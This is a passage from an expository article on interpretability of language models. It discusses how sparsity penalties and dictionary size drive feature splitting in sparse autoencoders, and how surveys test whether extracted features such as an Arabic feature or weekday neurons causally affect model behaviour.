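| 3 | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 3, 1 and 1 | 0 |

The last two descriptions both reproduce the activations exactly, yet they disagree on which features are polytopic and whether any neuron is polysemantic.

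A sparsity penalty also influences the choice. With directions of length 1, the two-feature description represents Monday with a single strength of 2, while the three-feature description uses strengths of √3 and 1, which add up to 2.73. The penalty therefore favours separate features for Monday and Tuesday, even if the network computes "day of the week" separately and adds the particular day. The penalty also shrinks the strengths. For a single feature with strength a, the loss is lowest at a − λ/2, so a penalty of λ = 0.2 reduces a strength of 1 to 0.9 and removes any feature weaker than 0.1.

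The same thing happens with real dictionaries, and Bricken and colleagues call it feature splitting. With 512 features, their autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. If each feature had 27 neurons, like the Arabic feature, the average neuron would have 216 meanings in the dictionary of 4,096 features and 6,912 in the dictionary of 131,072.

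The researchers reply that splitting reveals finer distinctions that the network really makes. Of the three base64 features, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third, which puzzled them at first, responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit feature was also less likely to predict another digit, which is correct because the tokenizer would have combined two adjacent digits into one token. Features from the same family point in similar directions, so a small dictionary can summarize a larger one. However, the families don't form a neat tree, because features can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows.

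Shafran and colleagues use the weekday neurons to make a related argument. If a network builds specific features by adding a few neurons to a shared core, a smaller dictionary should find the general feature and a larger one should find the specific features. Feature splitting would then reflect how the network combines its neurons.

The reply is convincing for particular distinctions that an intervention confirms. Amplifying Monday's exclusive neurons has the same effect whether we describe them as a feature of their own or as part of a larger one. But the reply doesn't justify the counts, because the number of features, the neurons per feature and the meanings per neuron all change with the size of the dictionary. The dictionaries are also all incomplete. The one with 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest preserved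 94.5 per cent.

### Does the model use an extracted feature?

The two surveys from 2026 require more than a convincing description of a feature. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and a successful probe supports a claim near the bottom. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes, because a feature we can describe accurately may not affect that behaviour.

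They also report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues had found something similar for random language models, but here the model is trained and the dictionary is almost random. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder has found the model's own directions.

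Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature already requires such an intervention. Their survey lists failures of sparse autoencoders: dead features, duplicates, splitting, and features that change between training runs. They consider semi-nonnegative factorisation competitive with autoencoders in small evaluations but say large comparisons are scarce. Shafran and Geva co-wrote the survey, so its assessment of the factorisation isn't independent.

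By these standards, the Arabic feature has the best support of the examples here. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, adding it made the model produce Arabic text, and a second model had a closely matching feature. The only evidence for the weekday core comes from amplifying it, although it would be simple to test what happens when it is removed as the model is about to name a day. The sets of neurons in RoBERTa affect the model's decisions, but nobody has yet established which features they represent.
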